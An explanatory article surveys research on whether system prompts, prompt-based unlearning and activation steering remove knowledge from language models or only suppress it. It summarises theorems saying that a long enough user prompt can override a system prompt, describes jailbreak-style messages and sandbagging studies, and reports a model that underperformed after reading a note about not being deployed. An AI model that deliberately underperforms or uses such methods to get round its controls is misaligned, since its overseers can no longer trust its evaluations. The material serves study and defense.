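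The replacements work inside the model's attention layers. Guo and Du's method lets the picture attend to the unwanted words but reverses the sign of what those words contribute. On deliberately awkward requests, such as a bicycle without wheels, it scored 0.42 to 0.55 for leaving out the unwanted part, compared with 0.30 for ordinary guidance in slower models. The low score for ordinary guidance shows that negative prompts often fail. Guo and Du's method also needs the model to recognise the unwanted thing, because the cancellation is strongest where the picture attends most to the unwanted words.

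Self-debiasing, a counterpart to negative guidance for language models, uses what a model has learned about toxic text to steer its writing away from toxicity. Schramowski and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of their own method and as a way of making a model's output less toxic. That result concerns suppression and doesn't establish how much of the toxic text a user could recover with the control in place.

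## Does a system prompt take knowledge away from a language model?

A system prompt is additional text in the model's input, and it has more influence than the user's message only because developers train models to give it priority. Some models have no separate place for it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard format for Google's Gemma-3-27B joins the operator's text to the user's message.

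Instructing a model to answer as though it had never heard of a subject can therefore only change how it uses what it has learned.

### A prompt changes the odds

A language model learns from text by people who behave in many different ways, some expert and some ignorant, some polite and some abusive. The mixture account describes the model's output distribution as a weighted sum over such ways of behaving. With two of them, it is

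P(text) = α · P₋(text) + (1 − α) · P₊(text)

where P₋ is the distribution of text that shows the unwanted behaviour, P₊ is the distribution of text that doesn't, and α is the weight of the unwanted one. A prompt leaves P₋ and P₊ alone. It changes how much each contributes to what comes next, because a prompt that is more typical of P₋ is evidence for P₋. In odds, the rule is

odds after the prompt = odds before the prompt × P₋(prompt) ÷ P₊(prompt)

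Suppose a model without instructions shows some behaviour with odds of 1 to 10. The operator adds a system prompt that is 100 times likelier in text without the behaviour, so the odds fall to 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.001. A user then supplies four independent pieces of contrary context, each ten times likelier in text with the behaviour. Together they multiply the odds by 10,000, raising them to 10 to 1, a probability of about 0.91. Without the system prompt, the user would have needed only two pieces to reach the same odds.

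Multiplication can raise any weight except zero. A system prompt could set a behaviour's weight to zero only if the prompt's text could never occur alongside that behaviour. On the mixture account, then, a system prompt suppresses a behaviour without removing it.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived theorems from this account. They score each sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of what it writes. If the badly behaved component has any weight above zero, they prove, some prompt will pull the model's average down to that component's level, within a margin ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

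(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β is the minimum evidence, on average, that each further sentence from the bad component adds. The prompt's length depends on the weight α only through its logarithm, so making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences. For the behaviours they tested, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 and log 1/α at 18 to 30, which corresponds to weights between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With ε at 0.1, even the values that require the longest prompt, log 1/α = 30 and β = 5, give under seven sentences.

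A further theorem shows that even with a system prompt, the user can always succeed by writing enough text. The length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt, plus a term that grows with its square root. The user can also always succeed in a conversation, but needs still more text because the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for good behaviour.

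Wolf and colleagues tested the predictions on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat. No one can extract the bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave disagreeably and used that instead. Text from this copy made the original model disagreeable too after about three sentences, as the theory predicted, and a default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

The theorems depend on strong assumptions. The bad component must stay bad whatever the prompt, and each new sentence must keep adding evidence however long the text is. The system prompt theorem also limits how far the two components can differ, and it treats the system prompt as text that the good component might have written. Most importantly for operators, the mathematics gives the system prompt no priority over later text. If training taught a model to disregard contrary text in a user's message, such text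 would carry almost no evidence, β would be close to zero, and the guaranteed length could exceed what any model can read.

The odds example also assumed independent pieces of context, whereas real context brings diminishing returns. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured these returns on Llama-3.1-8B. They showed the model up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered questions about itself in the manner of, for example, a narcissist, then measured the probability that its next answer would fit the persona. In slightly altered notation, their formula is

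log odds of the persona = b + a·m + g·N^(1−d)

The term b is the odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, and d is the discount for diminishing returns. If d were 0.5, doubling the evidence would take four times as many examples. The term a·m is the effect of activation steering at strength m. On this view, context adds evidence, steering changes the prior odds by the same amount whatever the input, and the two effects add on the log scale. Steering against a persona therefore raises the number of examples needed to bring it back.

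When log odds rise steadily, probability follows an S-shaped curve, so the model should hardly react to early examples and then switch quickly. Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern. Their predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out measurements and at 0.97 with the number of examples needed for the persona to take over.

The formula fits impressively well, but the evidence for it is narrow. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants to average behaviour rather than to single answers, and they considered only one concept and its opposite at a time. They also assumed that the model represents the concept along a single direction in its activations. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini. The experiments varied example exchanges, not system prompts, so applying the formula to an operator's instructions is an extrapolation.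 A model can also act as though it were updating odds without containing separate components that correspond to P₋ and P₊.

### How well system prompts hold

The theorems don't cover how much priority a model gives the system prompt over the user's message, which varies widely between models. Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements that a program can check, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose. Given one requirement alone, each of eight models complied at least 94 percent of the time. When the system prompt contained one requirement and the user's message contained the other, the models followed the system prompt in 10 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the model.

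The researchers also placed both requirements in the user's message to isolate the effect of the system prompt. Moving one requirement from there into the system prompt raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and lowered it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B. When the user's message imitated the style of a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its rules, compliance in the two Llama models fell to 2 percent or less. The three models that favoured the system prompt showed no comparable drop.

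Even when the model follows a conflicting instruction instead of the system prompt, its activations contain information about the conflict. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations just before its answer predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for a prediction from the type and wording of the conflict alone. Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 percent on four of the conflicts by steering along a related direction. They caution that rules about format and style may not behave like rules about safety.

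*IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer, comes closer to operators' concerns. Its 2,688 scenarios include limits on topics, disclosing information and using tools. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system prompt's rule over a conflicting user request 84.6 percent of the time on average. They were least reliable at following rules about which tools they may call. When a tool returned text with instructions that conflicted with the user's request, the models kept to the request only 69.6 percent of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. Each scenario has a single user message built from a template, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when a user tries again after a refusal.

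*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks on which models follow instructions less reliably as the context gets longer and the instructions get more complex.

### Prompts as a substitute for unlearning

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) compared short, generic prompts and simple filters with fine-tuning on three tests of unlearning, and concluded that the prompts and filters could achieve comparable results. A system prompt that only suppresses knowledge should do worse than training a model to forget, but that difference was hard to see on the benchmarks of 2024.

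One test uses 300 questions about the Harry Potter books and scores how familiar with the series the answers sound. A one-paragraph instruction to answer as if the model had never known the series halved Llama-2-7B's score, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. The same instruction worked better on larger models. GPT-4 with the prompt scored lower than every Llama model, including the fine-tuned ones, often by declining to answer. The prompt also cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning unrelated to Harry Potter, from 57.7 to 18.9 percent, while 120 steps of fine-tuning cut it only to 55.7 percent.

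On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, the prompt didn't change the model's responses at all. The model had learned the answers almost word for word during earlier fine-tuning. Under the mixture account, one line of text may have been too little evidence against answers with such a large weight. A filter that searched for the authors' names blocked 92 to 100 percent of the forbidden answers and none of the permitted ones.

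The third test was WMDP, the multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the filter row, a second model classified each question as suitable or unsuitable for an ordinary college exam. For questions classified as unsuitable, the software added an instruction to answer at random and incorrectly.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General knowledge (MMLU) |
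|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| System prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Filter and prompt | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |
| RMU (changes the weights) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |

"Comparable" overstates the prompt's effect here. Guessing would score about 25 percent, and the model originally scored 38.7 points above that in biology. The prompt lowered the biology score by 15 points, while RMU lowered it by 32.5. The prompt also lowered the general knowledge score by 12 points, because the model applied the instruction to harmless questions. Combining the prompt with a filter avoided most of that loss.

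Each benchmark scored only the model's outputs, so a method that left every weight unchanged could pass as unlearning. Thaker and colleagues make this point and call for measures that can distinguish such methods from those that change the weights. They also assumed curious but honest users, who ask about the forbidden subject without trying to get around the prompt, and they acknowledge that prompts may be easier to defeat because the original data is still in the weights. Researchers still use such prompts for comparison. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), for instance, includes one telling the model that it knows absolutely nothing about the subject.

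Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, took the idea further by altering the prompt after the model has turned it into vectors. When a separate classifier flags a question about the forbidden subject, the software corrupts one number in each token's vector. The software sets the strength of the corruption in advance so that the model scores about as well as one that never saw the subject. On multiple-choice questions, the target can be the score expected from random guessing. The method worked on 100 models with up to 236 billion parameters.

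Liu and colleagues describe imposing an "unlearned state" on an intact model. The description is accurate if the state belongs to the run and not to the model. The corruption prevents the question from reaching the model in usable form, and the model still fully answers any question the classifier misses. Here too, the evidence of forgetting comes from outputs alone.

### Models told to answer wrongly

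In another kind of experiment, researchers examine what happens to a model's knowledge while a prompt suppresses it. They instruct the model to answer questions incorrectly, then look for signs of the correct answers.

Test scores alone are sometimes enough to show that a model keeps its knowledge under a system prompt. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) gave Llama-3-8B four-option grade-school science questions. It answered 94 percent correctly under an honest prompt and 4 percent under a system prompt that told it to answer incorrectly. A model that had lost the knowledge would have had to guess, and would have scored about 25 percent. To score 4 percent, it had to identify the right option, or at least come close, and then avoid it. This argument works only when the score is well below chance, so it doesn't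 apply when a prompt makes a model guess or decline to answer.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first, rough attempts to recover the lost score. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights, hoping to disrupt the underperformance before damaging the knowledge. Because this changes the weights, it isn't strictly a recovery test. For each model, they divided the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. Phi-3-medium, told to fail the same kind of science questions, reached 10.3 times its starting score, while the same model without that instruction gained only 3 percent. The ratio rose significantly in all 17 pairings of a prompted model with a benchmark.

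Such ratios make the recovery look larger than it was. A tenfold rise is possible only from a starting score below 10 percent, and part of the rise only brings the model back to chance. In the most striking case, Mistral Large was not told to fail. It came across a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well in mathematics, and its score on 30 problems dropped to 66.6 percent. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30.

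*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, then compared several ways of drawing out hidden capabilities. According to Le and colleagues, it found that prompting and fine-tuning could work but adding a steering vector to the activations failed, and it recommended fine-tuning. Le and colleagues set out to challenge the finding about steering.

### Reference-grafting

Their method, reference-grafting, keeps the system prompt in place and leaves the weights alone, but the tester needs full access to the model's activations. It starts with about 40 questions, each of which the model processes twice, once under the honest prompt and once under the prompt to fail. At each layer, the difference between the average residual stream vectors in the two conditions gives a direction v. The tester also records t, how far along v the honest activations lie on average. When the model next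 runs under the prompt to fail, the software replaces the activation x with

x − (x·v)v + t·v

This replaces the activation's component along v with the honest value. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to x, so the result depends on where x started, whereas grafting always sets x to the same point along v. If t is zero, grafting deletes the direction from x.

A search then picks the few layers where the edit brings the model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones, without using the correct answers. The software writes the same value for every question, so the edit can't supply the answers either. This addresses the worry that a tester's input might contain the knowledge it seems to recover.

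For prompted models, the honest value was close to zero, so deleting the direction was enough. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, edits at one to three layers recovered 85 to 102 percent of the lost score. Edits at randomly chosen layers recovered 58 to 64 percent, and edits along a random direction failed. The edits did not harm the models' performance under the honest prompt.

Recovery varied more across five models, from 24 to 100 percent. The table shows accuracy in percent. The scores after the edit are derived from the other figures.

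| Model | Honest prompt | Told to fail | After the edit | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94 | 4 | 86 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 22 | 32 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98 | 92 | 96 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 90 | 86 | 90 | 1.00 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 32 | 18 | 24 | 0.43 |

Most of these fractions carry little information. The tests had 100 questions, so Qwen2.5-1.5B's perfect recovery amounts to about four questions, and Qwen3-4B lost only six points. TinyLlama ended at 24 percent, which is no better than guessing, and scored only 32 percent without the instruction. Le and colleagues label all three results as merely indicative. Of the other two models, the edit clearly succeeded on Llama-3-8B but clearly fell short on Llama-2-7B, where it recovered only 10 of 42 lost points. The small loss on Qwen2.5-1.5B is also hard to reconcile with the two-model experiment, for which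 they report large losses on the same model. The results may differ because they used a differently worded instruction for models on which the plain one had little effect. In a separate comparison, grafting at five layers recovered 80 percent of the loss on Llama-3.2-3B.

The prompted results therefore establish that an edit can restore the score in some models. They don't show how often it would.

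### Disrupting an instruction or recovering knowledge

A sceptic could accept all of this but object that the edit didn't recover anything. The system prompt instructed the model to answer wrongly, and the edit stopped that instruction from working, so the model answered normally again. Deleting the system prompt would have had the same effect.

Le and colleagues tested models that had no such instruction to disrupt. They trained eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They took the honest activations from runs with the password and tested each method on runs without it. Grafting recovered 94 to 101 percent of the lost score on every model. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 percent, but it needed labelled answers and changed the weights. Noise injection recovered at most 3 percent, whereas Tice and colleagues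 had seen three- and fivefold rises on their two password-locked models. The two studies used different models and measures, so the later result limits how widely the earlier one applies but does not refute it.

The locks behaved like a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, activations lay at about −28 along the direction when the model was locked and at +68 when it was unlocked. As the tester moved the value from one to the other, accuracy stayed low, rose steeply around 61 percent of the way, at about +31, and then levelled off. Deleting the direction sets the value to zero, which is 29 percent of the way. Deletion recovered a third of the lost score on average, with a range of 6 to 101 percent across the eleven models. Le and colleagues think the threshold explains why steering had failed in *The Elicitation Game*, since steering that stops short of it has almost no effect.

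Le and colleagues also tested the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Grafting recovered 99 and 94 percent on two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44 percent on Gemma-2-9B. *The Elicitation Game* had found that only fine-tuning worked for writing code, but grafting recovered 92 to 105 percent in three models specialised for code and 39 percent in a general one. Le and colleagues had locked these models themselves, and the locks may have been easier to open. The study thus overturns the earlier conclusion about steering for multiple-choice questions and weakens it for code.

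The trained locks show that grafting does more than override instructions, which answers the sceptic's objection. But other results in the same study suggest that prompted and trained suppression work differently. In four models, the direction for the prompt was almost at right angles to the direction for the trained lock. Grafting along the prompt's direction recovered about 0 percent from the trained lock, and grafting along the lock's direction gave low and erratic recovery from the prompt. Within either kind of suppression, the direction hardly depended on the subject. For example, a direction that Le and colleagues fitted to grade-school science also recovered hazardous biology answers from a trained lock.

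The sceptic's description of what a system prompt removes is mostly right, and it supports the case for suppression. Changing one value at a few layers restored most of Llama-3-8B's score, even though the instruction was still in the context and the weights were the same. So the prompted run still contained what the model needed to answer correctly, and only the instruction kept it from doing so. An auditor can collect the honest activations by running the model without the system prompt, but a user of a hosted service can't use the method because they have no access to activations.

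### Where grafting failed

Le and colleagues also tried grafting on a model with a second layer of protection, circuit-breaking. This training diverts a model's activations from their normal course when it receives certain inputs, here any question without the password. Grafting had recovered 99 percent on the plain lock, but it recovered −11 percent after circuit-breaking, meaning the edited model did slightly worse than the locked one. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent. More elaborate edits, which moved the activations almost exactly to where they would have been with the password, recovered at most 2 percent.

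With the password, the model still scored within four points of its original accuracy, so the capability remained, though these tests alone would suggest it had gone. Removing the weights that circuit-breaking had added restored the plain lock. Le and colleagues think the diversion acts again at later layers and undoes any fixed edit made earlier. They note attacks tailored to each input have defeated circuit-breaking elsewhere.

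A test can also easily overstate how much a method recovers, as happened with the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*. Grafting seemed to recover 89 percent when Le and colleagues scored only the letter of the chosen option. But much of the model's text was incoherent when they let it write freely, and the figure fell to 35 percent when they counted only coherent answers.

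## Does activation steering delete what it steers away from?

Reference-grafting edits a model's activations to restore suppressed answers, but developers more often edit activations to keep a behaviour out of a model's answers. They can add a fixed vector to the residual stream, which deletes nothing, or project a direction out of it. Projection deletes something, but usually much less than the whole concept the direction is meant to represent.

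### Adding a direction and projecting one out

Both operations need a direction that represents the unwanted behaviour. The simplest way to find one is to subtract average activations, as in reference-grafting, but here one average comes from examples that show the behaviour and the other from examples that don't. Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction d of length one. This doesn't take much data. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used 256 training examples. In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) computed a separate vector for each category of harm, such as physical harm or adult content. In one version they kept only the half of their example pairs whose activations differed most, because they expected the other half to be mostly noise.

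For an activation h, the two operations are

addition: h' = h + αd

projection: h' = h − d(d·h)

A negative α steers away from the behaviour. The number d·h is how far h extends along d. Projection subtracts exactly that much, leaving h with no component along d.

If h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), then d·h = 3. Projecting out d gives (0, 4), and so does adding αd with α = −3. On a second input, (1, 4), projection still gives (0, 4), but addition gives (−2, 4).

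Addition shifts every input by the same amount, so the two inputs are still two units apart after the edit. A later layer could undo the edit by adding 3 back, or could respond at a different threshold. Projection sends both inputs to the same point, so no computation from that vector alone can recover which input it came from.

But projection deletes information along only one direction. Suppose that a later layer reads the activation along (0.6, 0.8). From the first input, (3, 4), it gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0 before projection and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 after. Whether the layer can still detect the concept depends on which coordinates the concept changes. If the concept is the difference between (3, 4) and (1, 4), the layer now gets 3.2 from both and can't distinguish them. If the concept is the difference between (3, 4) and (1, 2), then d captured only part of it, and the layer can still distinguish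 the inputs because it gets 3.2 from one and 1.6 from the other.

Projection also acts only where the developer applies it. Of the five steering methods compared in *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), one projects a direction out at every layer and every token, while another adds a vector at a single layer and only after the user's instruction. If a projection covers only one layer, later layers can write along d again, using information in other directions or at tokens that the edit skipped.

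The arithmetic shows only what a later layer could do. The model's weights are fixed, and ordinary training did not optimize them to reverse a particular edit. Only experiments can show whether the model uses the surviving information.

### What linear concept erasure guarantees

A better choice of d would have solved the problem in the example. The difference between (3, 4) and (1, 2) is (2, 2), so d would be (0.707, 0.707). Projecting out that direction sends both points to (−0.5, 0.5). If the points are the averages of two classes, both classes now have the same average.

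Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. They call this condition linear guardedness. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. One half of the proof uses the fact that, under the usual (convex) ways of scoring errors, a linear classifier's average loss is never lower than it would be if every input sat at the average of its class. When the class averages are equal, that bound is the loss of a constant guess.

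Many edits satisfy the condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. In simplified notation it is

h' = h − W⁻¹PW(h − average h)

The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁻¹ reverses the rescaling. Plain projection skips the rescaling, so it can discard more of what the concept's direction shares with other features.

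Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model from Google. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict the person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

Belrose and colleagues argue that a model can't use a concept if no classifier of a certain kind can find it in a layer's activations, provided those classifiers are expressive enough compared with the model. A linear classifier is much less expressive than the rest of a transformer. They defend linear methods by citing research that found networks often encode features linearly, so preventing linear classifiers from finding a concept might be enough in practice.

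### Readers that the guarantee does not cover

A non-linear classifier can detect a concept even when the class averages match. For example, one number in the activation might be −1 or 1 equally often when the concept is present, and always 0 when it is absent. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from the number, but its square is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, count LEACE among the methods that fail against non-linear classifiers.

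Preventing a neural network from recovering a concept removes more of the other information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, worked with the same kind of biographies. Before erasure, a small neural network identified gender with 99.4 percent accuracy. To reduce this to 55.9 percent, close to the chance level of 53.5, they kept only 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.0 to 65.5 percent. Keeping 50 dimensions hid gender slightly better and reduced accuracy on professions to 54.1 percent.

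Part of that loss came from the method. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) kept accuracy on professions at about 74 percent, with gender accuracy at about the same level as before. They trained one network to remove gender from the activation and another to rebuild the original from the first network's output and the gender label. They prove that this protects against every reader if the rebuilding is perfect and the first network's output is independent of gender, but they acknowledge that training on a finite sample may achieve neither. Belrose and colleagues suspect that a general guarantee against non-linear readers is impossible without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated.

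In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) use chest X-rays to show that even the linear guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the edit, and only for the population as a whole. They wanted to share image vectors that a hospital could use to detect a collapsed lung but not a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In their data, 88 percent of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without a tube.

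Suppose a linear score is one point higher when the lung has collapsed. Collapse then raises the average score by 0.88 among images with a tube and by 0.11 among the rest. LEACE makes the two overall averages equal, so among images with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must score 0.77 lower on average. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use this difference to help detect the tube. He et al. found that tube status remained detectable within each diagnosis after LEACE. Any such erasure leaves this kind of trace if the vectors still carry a linear signal for the diagnosis and the diagnosis is associated with the tube. A developer would face the same problem when trying to erase a hazardous subject but keep the ordinary technical language that usually comes with it.

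An edit at one layer changes the activations that every later layer receives, so edits fitted separately on the unedited model may fail when a developer applies them together. Belrose and colleagues therefore use a method they call concept scrubbing, which fits the edits in order from the first layer to the last, each on activations already changed by the earlier edits.

Belrose and colleagues tested erasure on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Erasing this information at every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model had evidently relied on what the edit removed. Erasing parts of speech from BERT one layer at a time had only mild effects up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the information mainly at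 layer 11. The earlier erasures may also have had mild effects because later layers worked out the parts of speech again from the surrounding words. Grammar is a much broader target than a hazardous skill, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts.

### Models that resist steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether a model can return to its task while an added vector keeps pushing it off topic. They asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them towards something unrelated at every token of the answer. The vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large number of features, many of them tied to a recognisable topic.

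McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength for each feature so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92. Another language model scored the answers, splitting them into separate attempts wherever the steered model openly started again, for instance by writing that it had made a mistake.

Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4 percent of responses, and in 3.8 percent of all responses its last attempt scored higher than its first. The four smaller Llama and Gemma models each improved in this way in less than 1 percent of responses. With an added instruction to get back on track after any drift, the 70B model restarted in 31.7 percent of responses and improved in 14.8 percent. No model restarted in the 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering caused the restarts.

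Models often returned to the task only partly. In one answer about probability, the model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then corrected itself and gave an explanation that scored 75 but still contained a stray reference to a law of optics. The 3.8 percent figure counts any improvement, however small, and leaves out models that gradually return to the task without an explicit correction. It is a share of responses, so it can't be compared with the recovered fractions from earlier experiments.

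Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so the restarts don't show that it detects the interference in its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer to continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of its corrections succeeded. The steered model restarted in 2 to 3 percent of cases in the matching comparison, and only about half of its corrections succeeded, so steering makes the correction harder.

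It is less clear how the model then stays on topic. In 447 cases, the researchers used a separate relevance score to compare continuations that the 70B model wrote with the steering on. Continuations averaged 8.7 with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after a stretch of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 when the model had written them after correcting itself. Recent on-topic text thus explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some process inside the model. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts by a quarter, while zeroing random features did not reduce successful corrections, so the 26 features contribute but are only part of the explanation.

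These results support the view that adding a steering vector leaves a model's knowledge intact. The model had to use what it had learned about probability to explain it under steering. An instruction included with the question made successful returns to the question almost four times as common, and it required no access to the model's internals.

These results are much weaker evidence about safety controls. McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards irrelevant topics and never tried to suppress the subject of the question. A developer who steers a model away from a hazardous subject chooses a direction tied to what the user is asking for. The model may then give a fluent, harmless answer without the obvious mistakes that seem to prompt a restart. McKenzie and colleagues describe resistance to safety-relevant steering as an open question. They also point out that a model can't distinguish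 helpful steering from hostile steering, so resistance could protect it against tampering or interfere with a safety control.

### The usable range of strength

A developer can't overcome a model's resistance just by steering harder. When McKenzie and colleagues varied the steering strength, weak steering had little effect and strong steering made the model repeat itself. The model most often returned to the task successfully at a strength slightly below the one that lowered first-attempt scores to 30.

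Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, offers a geometric account of this range for the simplest case, in which the added vector is the output direction of a single neuron. Each layer normalises the residual stream before reading it, which discards its length and keeps its direction. What matters, then, is how far the addition rotates the vector. If g is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the original, and the two start at right angles, the alignment of the result with the added direction is

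alignment = g ÷ √(1 + g²)

The alignment is 0.71 at g = 1 and never quite reaches 1, however large g becomes. The model's behaviour changes when the alignment passes one threshold, and its text turns into repetition or gibberish when the alignment passes another. Steering can control the behaviour only if the first threshold is lower than the second.

For harmless switches, such as making a model answer in Chinese instead of English, the first threshold was about 0.3. Qwen and Llama models broke down well above this, at g between 1.4 and 1.7 (an alignment of 0.81 to 0.86), but Gemma models broke down almost at it, at g = 0.31 (an alignment of 0.30). The account explains the range better than it predicts it. On 15 neurons that Liu had held back, it correctly predicted whether control was possible for 11, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 10.

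Steering can make text worse well before it becomes incoherent. Simai and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B away from toxic language with several methods. The table shows their results for one method, simple addition. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, so higher values mean less natural writing. Topicality measures how closely the continuation matches the prompt.

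| Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |

At the highest strength, toxicity falls by 82 percent, but perplexity almost doubles and the text becomes less relevant to the prompt. Some of the fall in toxicity may come from the model no longer responding to the prompts. Simai and colleagues' method did somewhat better when its text was similarly on topic, but it had the same trade-off.

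### Side effects that ordinary checks miss

A steered model can pass the usual tests and still be easier to abuse. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to refuse fewer harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about making a prop knife for a play. They then tested the models' general ability and their responses to openly harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak in front. The table shows another model's safety ratings of the responses, from 0 to 100, for steering by difference of averages. The steered scores are the baselines plus the reported changes.

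| Model | Harmful requests, unsteered | Steered | With a jailbreak, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 93 | 55 | 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88 | 86 | 60 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 87 | 92 | 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | 96 | 60 | 44 |

Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. A developer who ran only those tests and the plain harmful requests would probably have judged the steering safe for most of the models. With a jailbreak, however, safety scores fell by 15 to 28 points. The other four methods also lowered these scores. One of them makes the direction it projects out perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusals, to protect those refusals, but Llama-3.1-8B's score still fell by 25 points.

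Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the Qwen model's activations, where harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A direction that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. This steering made models less cautious, so the experiment didn't test steering as a safeguard. But a direction meant to suppress a hazardous subject could have the same weakness if developers fit it to plain requests and users disguise theirs.

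Steering can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to its target. Siu and colleagues steered three models to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and measured what else changed across 17 datasets. Reasoning stayed largely stable. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or needlessly prolonging a conversation, were the most vulnerable, worsening by up to 76 percent. Steering against one kind of hallucination shifted political views to the left in a Gemma model and to the right in a Llama model.

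Siu and colleagues also divided each method's effect on its target by its side effects. For steering towards harmful answers, the two projection methods scored between 4.5 and 9.4 wherever the paper reported a ratio, and the three additive methods never reached 1. The direction projected out here represents the model's tendency to refuse, so the result shows that projection can strongly suppress a behaviour, not that it can delete knowledge. For reducing bias, though, one of the additive methods had the best ratio on two of the three models.

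### Steering away from harmful answers

Ghosh and colleagues come closest to using steering as a control against hazards. They added their category vectors to the attention activations of Llama models and asked harmful questions from a published set. In Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe responses fell from 80–92.5 percent to zero in all three categories tested, but the coherence of the answers also fell by 33–41 percent. In Llama-2-7B, unsafe responses fell only from 70–80 percent to 55–65 percent. These are the best results among the settings they tried.

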